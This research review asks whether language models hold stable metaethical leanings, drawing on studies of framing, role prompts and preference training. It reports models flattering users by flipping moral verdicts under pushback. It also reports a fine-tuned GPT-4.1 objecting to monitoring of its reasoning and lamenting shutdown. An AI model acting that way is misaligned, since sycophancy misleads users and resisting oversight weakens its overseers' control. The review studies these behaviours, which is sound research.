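Negation is a harder test than paraphrase. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model's moral stance can stay the same under new formatting, reordered instructions and paraphrases, but still depend on whether the sentence is positive or negative. People have this weakness too, but PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models were far more sensitive than people to small differences in phrasing. A researcher should therefore ask both "Are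 there objective moral truths?" and "Is it true that there are no objective moral truths?", and check that the model answers yes to exactly one of them. Opper's question, "is ethics objective?", covers only the positive version.

Models can also give stable answers. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 items of a second questionnaire, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, the models' average scores barely changed (the correlation between the two versions was 0.99). They report no paraphrasing test for the survey that contains the moral questions, where they varied only the order of the options.

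### When the user has an opinion

In real conversations, users often reveal what they think before they ask. The closest test to a metaethical one is PHIL-Q, in which a user claims to be a philosopher, states a view, and asks what the model thinks. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) describes the set as 109 philosophical topics combined with nine user identities. Mistral's models sided with the user about 72% of the time. In one example, about a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 model each agreed with two users who held opposite views.

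More recent models haven't necessarily improved. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used the same philosophy items, plus similar ones on politics and language technology. The finished versions of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, sided with the user 92 to 94% of the time. If the users' views were evenly divided, a model with fixed views would side with them about half the time. The score leaves out replies that take no clear side, so answering "philosophers disagree" doesn't count as resisting the user's view. Both studies also average over many topics, so the models could be more or less firm on moral realism than on a priori knowledge.

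Large commercial models differ widely in how often they change a moral verdict when a user disagrees. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 240 short first-person stories and asked whether what the narrator did was wrong or acceptable. A user then asserted the opposite verdict, and the model answered again. Because models sometimes change their answers without any pushback, the researchers also ran each conversation without the user's opinion and subtracted those changes. When the user expressed a fairly confident opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than when the user gave none. The difference was about 26 points for Claude Sonnet 5, about 3 for the older Sonnet 4.6, and zero for Opus 5.

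A model that resists a user's opinion may still give way when the user expresses doubt. Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict 15 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without saying which answer was right. Across the models, susceptibility to stated opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to doubt. A study of metaethical answers would need to include both users who say "I'm a realist" and users who only ask "are you sure?".

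Huang and Zhang also measured how settled each model was before the user spoke. If p is the share of a model's own answers that favour one verdict, its closeness to the boundary between the two verdicts is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

which is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict and 1 when it splits evenly. Over the ten models in the main analysis, a fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories with u of at least 0.35 than on stories with u = 0. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 was near its boundary, its effect reached 92 points.

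Suppose a model chooses constructivism over realism 12 times in 20. Then p is 0.6 and u is 0.8, well inside the range where verdicts were easiest to change. If answers about moral truth follow the same pattern as answers about these stories, one sentence from a realist could reverse the model's stated leaning.

A model that gives the same answer every time can still change it when a user disagrees. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 trial runs, then called it wrong after a single line of disagreement from the user.

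Models also seem easier to persuade of views close to their own. Wang and Koch gave models arguments for positions at chosen distances from the models' own on the seven-point scale. The models' average ratings closed 30 to 50% of the gap when the position was one or two steps away, but only 7 to 24% when it was four or more steps away. Metaethical positions don't lie on a numbered scale, but realism seems closer to constructivism than error theory does. A user might therefore find it fairly easy to talk a constructivist model into realism and much harder to convince it that nothing is morally wrong.

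Yielding to users on moral questions doesn't show that a model holds a particular metaethical view. Ranaldi and Pucci found that the better models ignored wrong hints about mathematics but sided with users on matters of opinion. When Wang and Koch repeated their experiment with a small set of factual questions, the effect of distance mostly disappeared, and Qwen-3.7-Max's answers didn't change. These models could be treating arithmetic, but not morality, as having right answers. But a realist can also be less sure about a dilemma than about a sum, and so change her mind more easily. The contrast was also reversed in at least one model. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 68 to 75 points on arithmetic and by only 13 on the moral stories, which is not a good reason to think it is a relativist about arithmetic.

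Larger and newer models aren't necessarily firmer, as the two Sonnets show. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) reports the same for models that process images as well as text. In several families, the larger versions gave up their moral stance more readily when a user rejected it. Judgments about society were also less stable than judgments about harm or care between people, apparently because they are more abstract, and the question of whether there are moral truths is among the most abstract.

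### Roles and long conversations

App developers often begin with an instruction that gives the model a role. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried four one-sentence roles on the models in their worldview survey: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

The philosopher role is the most relevant here, because the LessWrong prompt, "if you had opinions", could have made the models answer as a typical philosopher would. In the worldview survey, the AI agent and philosopher roles changed the fewest answers. The five largest shifts in the philosopher role concerned topics such as a spiritual dimension to reality and the unity of everything, and none concerned morality. That makes the worry about the LessWrong prompt a little less serious, although the survey's moral questions differ from LessWrong's.

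The tax evader role changed the most answers. Two of the five positions that shifted most were that moral standards are relative and that morality has a transcendent source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the role, saying it was not the accountant described. A model playing a criminal may give the metaethical views it associates with criminals, just as an actor can deliver a nihilist's speech without being a nihilist.

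A different instruction, 171 words long, set out four principles from contemplative traditions: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It changed more than half of the positions in the survey, and one of its largest effects was greater support for relative truth. The question on relative truth is about whether fundamental truths "about ethics, meaning, and the nature of reality" can hold for everyone everywhere, so a model could move toward the relative answer because its position on reality changed, even if its position on ethics stayed the same.

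For the third change, two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages on any subject they chose, and the model then took the survey with the whole dialogue in its context. Moral relativism and relative truth were among the five positions that shifted most across the six models. In four of the models, these dialogues tend to drift into spiritual language about silence and oneness, which could by itself encourage relativist answers about truth. But support for moral relativism also rose after dialogues that never became spiritual.

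Lopez-Sola and colleagues measure these changes with Hedges' g, which expresses the size of a shift relative to the variation in the data. For the worldview survey, they mark whether a shift reached 0.5, a medium effect, or 0.8, a large one, instead of giving every value. The exact figures they give for the contemplative instruction, 0.58 and 0.63, are for beliefs that the world is safe and alive, and don't measure a shift toward relativism.

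The greater weakness is that each model took the worldview survey after only one dialogue. It answered every question ten times, but always after the same conversation, and another dialogue might have shifted its answers differently. People also don't talk to assistants the way two copies of a model talk to each other. The result is a good reason to test metaethical answers late in real conversations, but it is only weak evidence of what those answers would be.

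In an exploratory analysis, shifts toward a relative moral standard correlated with more safe replies to harmful requests (0.66), but also with more refusals of harmless ones (0.53). These results were picked from 39 dimensions because they were among the strongest.

A conversation can also remove a leaning altogether. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 worldview questions when it was asked them without any prior conversation. After its dialogue it declined every one, explaining in one reply that it wouldn't "return to performing certainty about things I'm uncertain about".

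### What models take for granted in advice

Most people who ask an assistant about right and wrong want help with a practical problem and never raise metaethics. Suppose a man admits to reading his girlfriend's messages. The model could write "that was wrong" or "many people would consider that wrong", or suggest an apology without using any moral words. The first reply presents the wrongness as a fact, at least grammatically. The second only reports an opinion, and the third makes no moral claim.

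OpenAI's models seem to favour the third. Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady, gives models 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that the GPT-5 models largely avoid moral language in their reasoning and rely heavily on the user's preferences. This fits OpenAI's wish for less moral commentary in ordinary work, though the test can't show that the Model Spec caused it. Three models, one of them from the GPT-5 family, scored the replies by majority vote.

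Replies without moral language reveal almost nothing about a metaethical leaning, so the GPT-5 models' questionnaire answers could show a strong leaning that hardly ever appears in their everyday work. Philosophy Bench found large differences in how models act, with Claude refusing many requests that Grok carries out, but they concern duties and outcomes rather than metaethics.

Other studies of advice have measured how much models flatter users. One test, ELEPHANT, includes a measure of indirectness, which counts replies that avoid direct guidance. Yang and colleagues averaged this measure with two others, emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing, and their three finished models scored between 74% and 87%. But a reply can be indirect without hedging about morality. For example, "Only you can decide whether to stay with him" gives no guidance, but it doesn't suggest that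 right and wrong are relative.

ELEPHANT also uses 1,591 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair tells the same conflict from both sides, and the test records how often a model tells both parties they were not in the wrong. *PARROT* (2025) summarises the original results for 11 models and notes that the models often endorsed incompatible moral claims. A simpler explanation than relativism is that the model saw one side at a time and sided with whoever was writing.

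Nobody appears to have counted how often current models write "this is wrong" rather than "many people consider this wrong". Researchers could do this without much difficulty by collecting replies to ordinary requests for advice and sorting the moral claims into those stated plainly, those attributed to other people, and those with a condition attached ("if honesty matters to you"). They would also need to measure how often the models hedge factual claims. If a model writes "many historians believe" as often as "many people believe it's wrong", it hedges in general, and its moral hedging reveals little about its view of morality.

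Answers to questions about distant societies would reveal more about a model's stance on moral truth than answers to most requests for advice. For example, a user might ask whether it was wrong for the Romans to keep slaves. The answer "By modern standards, yes" leans toward relativism. "Yes, though few Romans thought so" implies that the Romans were mistaken, which fits realism or Kantian constructivism much better than cultural relativism.

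### Do scores on a questionnaire predict anything?

Research on other attitudes gives little reason to expect that a model that picks constructivism on a questionnaire will give advice consistent with it. Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with the same models' behaviour in realistic tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities. For morality, they advised people on real dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

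The scores correlated with each other as psychologists would expect. Models with higher sexism scores, for example, tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the correlations between scores and behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. On sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but wrote recommendation letters that praised women for their warm and generous spirit.

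A model that pairs realism with cognitivism, and gives the right answer about error theory, probably understands the questions. But this consistency doesn't show that its answers will hold outside the questionnaire. The models in Jung and colleagues' study also gave consistent answers, and those answers didn't carry over to the tasks.

One explanation they suggest is that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's training to avoid offence, while a request for a letter doesn't. The mismatch might be smaller for questions about moral truth, which are less inflammatory. A question like "is morality objective?" could still prompt a careful, academic tone that a request for advice never prompts.

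Their result also concerns differences between models. It shows that a model that scores higher than other models doesn't reliably rank higher in behaviour. If nearly all models leaned toward constructivism both on the questionnaire and in conversation, they would differ little from one another, and the correlation could be weak even though the shared leaning was real. To test whether the leaning carries over into conversation, researchers would have to compare each model's answers in the two settings.

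The realistic setting might even give steadier results. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt and found that wording moderately affected models' answers to a questionnaire about their values but hardly affected their decisions in concrete scenarios. In the older experiment by Röttger and colleagues, models' answers were also slightly more stable in free writing than in multiple choice, but perhaps only because the models disagreed with almost everything when they wrote freely.

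### How stable must a leaning be?

We shouldn't require a model's answers to be perfectly stable. Philosophers' answers about cognitivism may have depended on which question came just before, but that wouldn't mean they have no views. A fairer test is whether a model is at least as consistent as people who answer the same two versions of a question, which is the standard Jung and colleagues used for paraphrases.

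Some changes to a question, such as a synonym, a new order of options or a double negative, give a model no reason to answer differently, while others do. Suppose a model picks constructivism 60% of the time on average across ten wordings that differ only in such ways. If the share stays between 50% and 70% under every wording and realism always comes second, the model leans toward constructivism. If the share ranges from 20% to 95% and realism wins under four of the wordings, the model leans toward constructivism only under certain wordings. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims in this way, to the setting in which they were tested.

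A user's bare statement of opinion is only a slightly better reason to change an answer, so a model's leaning should persist after one too. The simplest test compares three conversations: one with a user who says she is a realist, one with a user who says he is a relativist, and one with a user who states no view. If the model agrees with both the realist and the relativist, its answer to the third user is a default for people who don't state a view. That default still matters to those people, but describing the model as a constructivist because of it would be misleading.

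Assigning the model a role is different. If the Assistant is one character among many that a model can play, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah think, then telling the model to be a tax evader changes who is speaking. The Assistant could still have a leaning that doesn't appear in that role. Long conversations fall somewhere in between. The user hasn't asked for another character, so a drift toward relativism after 60 messages should count as evidence against a leaning, or at least be reported alongside it.

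Neither the LessWrong test, the Qualia Garden poll, nor the worldview survey reports doing all of this for the questions about moral truth. Some of their results may still be more robust than others. The Political Compass models kept their general direction while their exact positions moved. Similarly, a model that switches between constructivism and realism may still consistently avoid the alternatives. No model in the Qualia Garden poll chose expressivism or error theory, and that could easily remain true even if different wording turned half of the constructivists into realists, though nobody has tested this.

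## How could training produce a leaning that nobody specified?

A model learns how to talk about moral truth even if its developer leaves the subject out of the specification. It could pick up a leaning from the text the base model learned to predict, or from the preferences of whoever rated its replies in post-training. It could also pick one up indirectly, from rules about other subjects such as politics or from what the developer teaches it to say about being an AI. All four sources could influence the same reply.

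### What the text contains

Most of the moral talk in a training set probably has nothing to do with metaethics. People write that a landlord behaved disgracefully or that a brother owes his sister an apology, and they use the same grammar as they do for the weather, whatever their metaethical views. A base model trained on such writing learns to produce "that was wrong" without adding "by the standards of my culture", so it will sound more like a realist than a relativist.

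Writing about morality tends not to treat moral claims as objectively true. A pollster can report how many Italians accept divorce without saying whether they are right. In online arguments about whether morality is objective, people often claim confidently that it's all relative. Philosophers mostly lean the other way, but they write only a small share of what people publish. Nobody appears to have counted how much of each kind of writing a training set contains, so this description is plausible but unmeasured.

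If a model's leaning comes from its training text, the same text could give it two different leanings. A question about a cruel neighbour resembles a letter to an advice column, and the likely continuation treats the cruelty as simply wrong. "Is morality objective?" resembles the start of a forum thread or a student essay, where a relativist answer or a tour of the positions is more likely. The popularity of constructivism is harder to explain this way, since few people outside philosophy have heard of it. But a reply that combines both kinds of writing, by saying that some things really are wrong and that humans worked morality out, may sound constructivist.

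### How raters' preferences change the answers

Post-training can preserve these leanings or change them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The developer first fine-tunes the base model on examples of good replies. The fine-tuned model then produces pairs of answers to the same question, and raters pick the one they prefer. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, r. The standard assumption connecting scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

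P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each half the time. If the scores differ by 0.405, raters choose the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time, and if they differ by 2.2, 90% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a question would not change these percentages.

The developer then trains the model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. Formally, training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how much the model's answers have changed (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The penalty keeps the model among the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately, and stops it giving one high-scoring answer every time. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

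new probability of a = old probability of a × exp(r_a / β) / Z

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets the rewards dominate. This account is still in use: *TLRS-DPO* (2026), from November 2026, starts from the same two ideas, although it writes exp(βr), so that a large β there means a weak hold.

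Suppose a user asks whether torturing someone for fun is objectively wrong, and the fine-tuned model has two answers. It says "yes, it is" 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it says that nearly everyone condemns torture but that philosophers disagree about whether morality is objective. Raters prefer this hedged answer 60% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Dividing one answer's new probability by the other's removes Z:

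hedged / realist = (0.40 / 0.60) × exp(0.405 / β)

With β = 1, the second factor is 1.5 and the ratio is 1, so the model gives each answer half the time. With β = 0.1, the second factor is about 58 and the ratio is about 38 to 1, so the model gives the hedged answer about 97% of the time. The table shows how often the model gives the hedged answer after training for other values of β and other rater preferences.

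| | 40% of raters' choices favour the hedged answer | 50% | 51% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 31% | 40% | 41% | 50% |
| β = 0.1 | 1% | 40% | 50% | 97% |
| β = 0.01 | almost 0% | 40% | 97% | almost 100% |

If raters are indifferent, the original 40 to 60 split stays the same for any β. If they have even a slight preference and β is small, that preference largely decides the outcome. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if the model initially gives two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer one of them, it ends up giving the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

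When a specification takes no position, training will either preserve the model's initial split between answers or turn raters' slight preference into something close to a rule. In the second case, the model's answers would be very consistent, and an outsider could easily mistake the effect of a 51–49 preference for a deliberate policy.

The 60% in the example is invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of how raters feel about hedged moral answers. But raters could produce the effect without having any view about moral truth. If hedged answers tend to sound more thoughtful, or constructivist answers tend to be a little longer and more balanced than realist ones, raters would only need to prefer thoughtful or balanced answers.

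Developers have a good reason to want this magnification. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes but shouldn't assert it half the time. Giving extra weight to the majority can also filter out rating errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this was probably noise. Such filtering works well for arithmetic. Whether it suits a moral question depends partly on whether the minority is mistaken or merely has a different attitude, which metaethicists dispute.

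### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes where perfect training would end, but real training can stop far short of that. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply supported, opposed or was neutral toward the position in question.

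Most of the leaning came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies before raters compare anything. A small Llama model's share of neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points when it was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and most of that rise came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. These shifts were similar to the slants of the examples, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat items were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca items were supportive. The people who compiled both sets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

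In the worked example, then, the starting split of 40 to 60 may come from example replies as much as from the original text. The example replies can also carry one model's habits into another. Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers. A developer that trains a model on such conversations could pass on an older model's way of discussing moral truth without having thought about the subject.

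Preference training on two standard datasets changed the models less. The researchers call the changes minimal, which is a slight understatement, since one method moved replies about climate change 27 points toward support. They found that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets differed mostly in length, tone and style rather than stance, so raters' choices carried little information about values.

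To test the effect of a clearer signal, the researchers wrote pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the pairs favoured support for immigration, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised the model's support by 53 points. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model, left it unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective used in PPO, so in theory the two have the same optimum. A developer's choice of algorithm can therefore affect a model's leaning as much as its raters' preferences do.

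Even if raters are indifferent, the reward model trained on their preferences may still favor some answers. Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it keeps some of that model's inclinations. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom". In their own experiments, Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to narrow the gap between Gemma and Llama, and the same amount did not close the gap between either of them and a third model family, Qwen.

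These tests used single words about values, not views about moral truth. But if a reward model has biases that don't come from its raters, training could change the original split even when raters are indifferent. The reward model could score constructivist answers slightly higher because of the text its base model learned from, and training could magnify that difference just as it would magnify a preference among raters.

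Bhatia and colleagues note that developers and researchers commonly use preference data that models wrote and other models scored. In one version, people supply only a written list of criteria and a language model makes the comparisons. If the criteria come from a specification that takes no position on moral truth, the rating model can only apply whatever leaning it already has. It may also be far more consistent than a crowd. If it picks the hedged answer 99% of the time, the reward gap is 4.6, and even with β = 1, training raises the probability of the hedged answer from 40% to about 98.5%.

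A model can even rate its own answers during training. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models to talk as if they had feelings and intentions. The original version of each model scored the new answers using criteria the researchers had written. If a model rated its own answers about moral truth without such criteria, training would reinforce the leaning it already had.

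Other methods change the formula. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), removing the penalty would send all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, and some newer methods no longer compare the model with its starting point. These methods are not necessarily more extreme in practice. One of them, SimPO, stops pushing the model toward the preferred answer once that answer is ahead by a set margin, and it moved models less than DPO did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with opposed replies. Developers also use a good deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, where people's preferences about moral answers don't affect the score.

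The formula multiplies the old probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports experiments on two older models in which training eliminated the minority answer when the model started out strongly favoring the other one. Raters also usually compare answers that the model itself produced, so if a model defends error theory once in a thousand replies, they will rarely have the chance to reward it. This could help explain why no model in the Qualia Garden poll chose expressivism or error theory, even if raters have no objection to either view.

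### Rules about other subjects

OpenAI's rules on balance apply mostly to contested questions such as abortion and taxation, but a model may learn more from them than how to discuss those topics. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the reply in any training example, and they predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to state that the United States had 38 states, as the country did in the late nineteenth century.

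A civil servant who has firm convictions about abortion but thinks it improper to share them at work would decline to take a side. So would someone who thinks there is no right answer. The two would give the same replies about abortion but different answers about moral truth, so a developer who trains only for balance doesn't control which of them its model comes to resemble.

The wording of the training replies could affect which character the model learns. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that must keep its instructions confidential. They expect that training it to say it doesn't know its instructions would make it more willing to lie, and that training it to say "I can't say" would not. Similarly, "I'd rather not take a side on abortion" fits the civil servant, while "there's no right answer, it depends on your values" fits the other character. Raters who care only about political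 balance might accept either reply.

The closest experimental evidence concerns ethical theories. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a moral outlook spreads from a narrow subject to a model's other answers. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful but gave it no safety training. They then wrote four constitutions. Three were based on consequentialism, deontology and Aristotle's account of virtue, and the fourth, called "subordinate", leaves all ultimate goals to humans.

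For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's replies to harmful requests until they fitted the text. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the small model on 500 rewritten replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones, with no preference training. In the narrow versions, all 500 rewritten replies dealt with a single subject, such as harassment. The researchers then asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements typical of different outlooks, and had Claude judge the replies. The table shows how often models agreed with the statements matching their own constitution.

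| Constitution | Matching statements | Before training | After training on harassment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontology | 63% | 96% |
| Consequentialist | Utilitarianism | 61% | 84% |
| Virtue | Virtue ethics | 93% | 95% |
| Subordinate | Deference to authority | 57% | 68% |

The first two models also came to agree less with each other's theory. The deontological model's agreement with utilitarian statements fell from 61% to 35%, and the consequentialist model's agreement with deontological ones fell from 63% to 32%. Agreement with virtue ethics was already too high to rise much. *MoralReason* (2025) reports a similar spread with reinforcement learning. Models rewarded for utilitarian or deontological reasoning also applied it to dilemmas they had not seen.

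Although the training covered a narrow subject, the rewritten replies argued in the language of each theory. When a user wanted to ruin a co-worker's reputation, for example, the deontological reply explained that the rightness of an action doesn't depend on whether it has good results. A model trained on hundreds of such replies is taught deontology through examples about harassment. A reply such as "Here are the main arguments on both sides of the tax debate" teaches much less philosophy, so any spillover from it should be weaker. The experiment also used one small model with light training.

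In one sample reply, the harassment-only deontological model refused to endorse always listening to superiors, saying that rightness depends on "alignment with moral truths". The deontological constitution discusses norms and duties at length but never mentions moral truths. This is only one reply, and the phrase may have come from the rewritten training replies, but it shows how a document about duties could lead a model to use realist language that the document's writers hadn't asked for.

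Under the subordinate constitution, the model should not set its own goals or values. The version trained on a broad range of harmful requests became evasive about nearly everything. Its agreement with virtue ethics fell from 93% to 42%, but it never explicitly disagreed with a virtue ethics statement. Training a model to leave values to other people can therefore make it noncommittal about ethics in general. The narrow subordinate models were much less evasive, so Del Pinal and colleagues' results don't show that this happens reliably.

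Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training for political balance affects a model's metaethical answers. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of a model on the same political questions: one on replies that decline to take a side, one on replies that say there is no right answer, and one on replies that take a side. If only the second copy then gave more relativist answers about moral truth, the cause would be the wording of the replies rather than the balance.

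### What models learn to say about themselves

A developer also has to decide what its model says when a user asks for its opinion. Ishikawa and colleagues cite rules that Glaese and colleagues wrote in 2022 to stop an assistant from claiming preferences, feelings or opinions, and think post-training generally follows the same principle. That is less true now that OpenAI reportedly lets GPT take a side when asked, but current models have learned from text that contains many replies from older assistants.

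A rule against claiming opinions can affect how a model answers moral questions if the model learns to treat moral judgments as opinions. An assistant would sound odd saying that, as an AI, it has no personal opinion on whether lead is denser than water. If it says this about whether torture is wrong, it seems to class the wrongness of torture with taste in music. This doesn't strictly follow, since people also have opinions about matters of fact, such as who will win an election. But a model that has given this reply to moral questions thousands of times in training may well carry the association into its answers about moral truth.

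Learning to describe its own origins could push a model in another direction, toward constructivism. Developers want models to say truthfully that their outputs come from training. A model that often says this might use it as a premise when asked about its moral views, as the Qualia Garden models did in their faulty argument for constructivism.

Experimental evidence suggests that training a model to make a claim about itself can also change other attitudes it expresses. *Consciousness Cluster* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. According to Ishikawa and colleagues' summary, the model also began to object to monitoring of its reasoning, express sadness about shutdown, and say that it deserved moral consideration, although none of this appeared explicitly in the training text. The effects were weaker in two other models. The researchers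 did not ask about metaethics, but the model's statement that it deserved moral consideration is a moral claim.

Marks and colleagues add that a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on the AIs described in its training text. Many of those are fictional, and a familiar kind of fictional robot studies human morality from the outside, as a local custom. They recommend adding stories about more admirable AIs to the training text. The writers will have to give these characters something to say about right and wrong, and a robot that says "I was built to value kindness" suggests a different metaethics from one that says "cruelty is wrong".

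## Does the evidence point to the training text or to later training?

One could test this by putting the same questions about moral truth to a base model and to each version its developer later made from it. A leaning already present in the base model came from the training text, while one that first appears in a later version came from some stage of post-training. Nobody appears to have published this test, so the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons on other subjects and from comparisons between finished models.

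### The missing experiment

A researcher could run this test on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two of the small open models that nearly always sided with users, because their makers have released copies from several points in training. The researcher could ask every copy the five-way question, varying the wording and the order of the options, and see when in training a leaning appears.

Suppose 20% of a base model's answers support constructivism and 40% support realism. After fine-tuning on example replies, each view has 30%, and after preference training constructivism has 60% and realism 20%. The natural logarithm of constructivism's share divided by realism's rises from −0.69 to 0 to 1.10. Fine-tuning therefore moved it 0.69 toward constructivism and preference training moved it another 1.10, whereas training on the text had left realism ahead. Using logarithms lets us add the contributions of the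 stages, because the preference formula multiplies the old odds.

Both the training text and later training might contribute. If the base model favoured constructivism by 45% to 30% and the finished model favoured it by 90% to 5%, the training text would account for the initial lead, and later training would account for its growth from 15 percentage points to 85.

The researcher would also have to control for format, because a base model has to receive the question as part of a document, while a finished model normally receives it in a conversation. If each were tested only in its own format, an effect of format could be mistaken for an effect of training. The researcher could separate the two by giving every copy the same plain text, and then also testing the finished copies in the conversation format.

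Recent training text makes the question harder to answer because it contains so many replies from older assistants. When a base model is given a transcript in which someone asks an assistant about morality, it may continue the way ChatGPT would have in 2023. A hedged answer would then come from the training text, but it would be there because of another developer's post-training. Testing a base model whose training text ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would avoid this problem, though such a model would be old and weak.

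### Before and after post-training

Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* describes an early large comparison that Ethan Perez and colleagues made in 2022. For each of many views, they had a language model write statements that a supporter would accept, and had people check a sample. They then tested whether models of seven sizes agreed with the statements, before and after preference training.

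Preference training made the models agree more with nearly everything, even opposed views such as liberalism and conservatism, Christianity and atheism, or utilitarianism and deontology. The increases were unequal, and one net effect was a shift toward virtue ethics and away from utilitarianism. Astral Codex Ten reports no results for cultural relativism or for moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong.

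The shift toward virtue ethics is still relevant because the raters may never have seen a question about it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the raters rewarded niceness and helpfulness, and that the models learned to answer every question as a nice, helpful person would. If so, a model could also pick up a view of moral truth by associating it with nice people. This mechanism is a guess. Virtue ethics is also a view about how to live, which a realist or an expressivist could hold, so a shift toward it need not change a model's view of moral truth.

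A researcher who asked only "Are there objective moral truths?" before and after preference training could easily be misled, because the trained model might say yes more often both to that question and to the opposite claim. The proposed explanation that trained models tell users what they want to hear doesn't account very well for this general rise in agreement. In the same study, the tendency to echo a user's politics grew with the size of the model and hardly depended on preference training. The training in the study also rewarded only helpfulness, whereas commercial assistants are trained for harmlessness too.

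More recently, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their second questionnaire, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the good, safe and alive scales, the base model scored within the human range and the post-trained model scored below it. On enticing, the base model scored slightly below the human range, and post-training made no clear difference.

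Random answering may explain part of the base model's closeness to people. Each item has six possible answers, scored from 0 to 5, so a model that picked at random would average 2.5 on every scale. The average person scores 2.88 on safe and 3.01 on alive, and 2.5 is within one standard deviation of both. It is just outside that range on good and well outside it on enticing. A base model that answered partly at random would therefore score fairly close to people on this test, and this one did vary more between runs than its post-trained version. Post-training may have made the model's answers more definite as well as changing them from cheerful to gloomy.

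Between the two versions, Meta trained the model on example replies, selected its best replies with a reward model, and applied direct preference optimisation. The comparison can't show which of these mattered. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suspect the harmlessness training, because a model that learns to look for danger in every request may come to describe the world as dangerous. They call for giving the same questionnaire to an open model at each stage of its training. They gave their longer worldview survey, which contains the questions on moral standards and the source of morality, only to the eight finished models. Giving it to the two Llamas as well would have come close to testing whether later training changes what a model says about moral truth.

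In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026), Kim, Winnie Street and colleagues altered the internals of three small finished models from Meta and Google to cancel one effect of safety training. They then asked the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The models' answers moved toward those of the public. On a scale from −1 for no to +1 for yes, their average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to −0.07, while the public's was +0.61.

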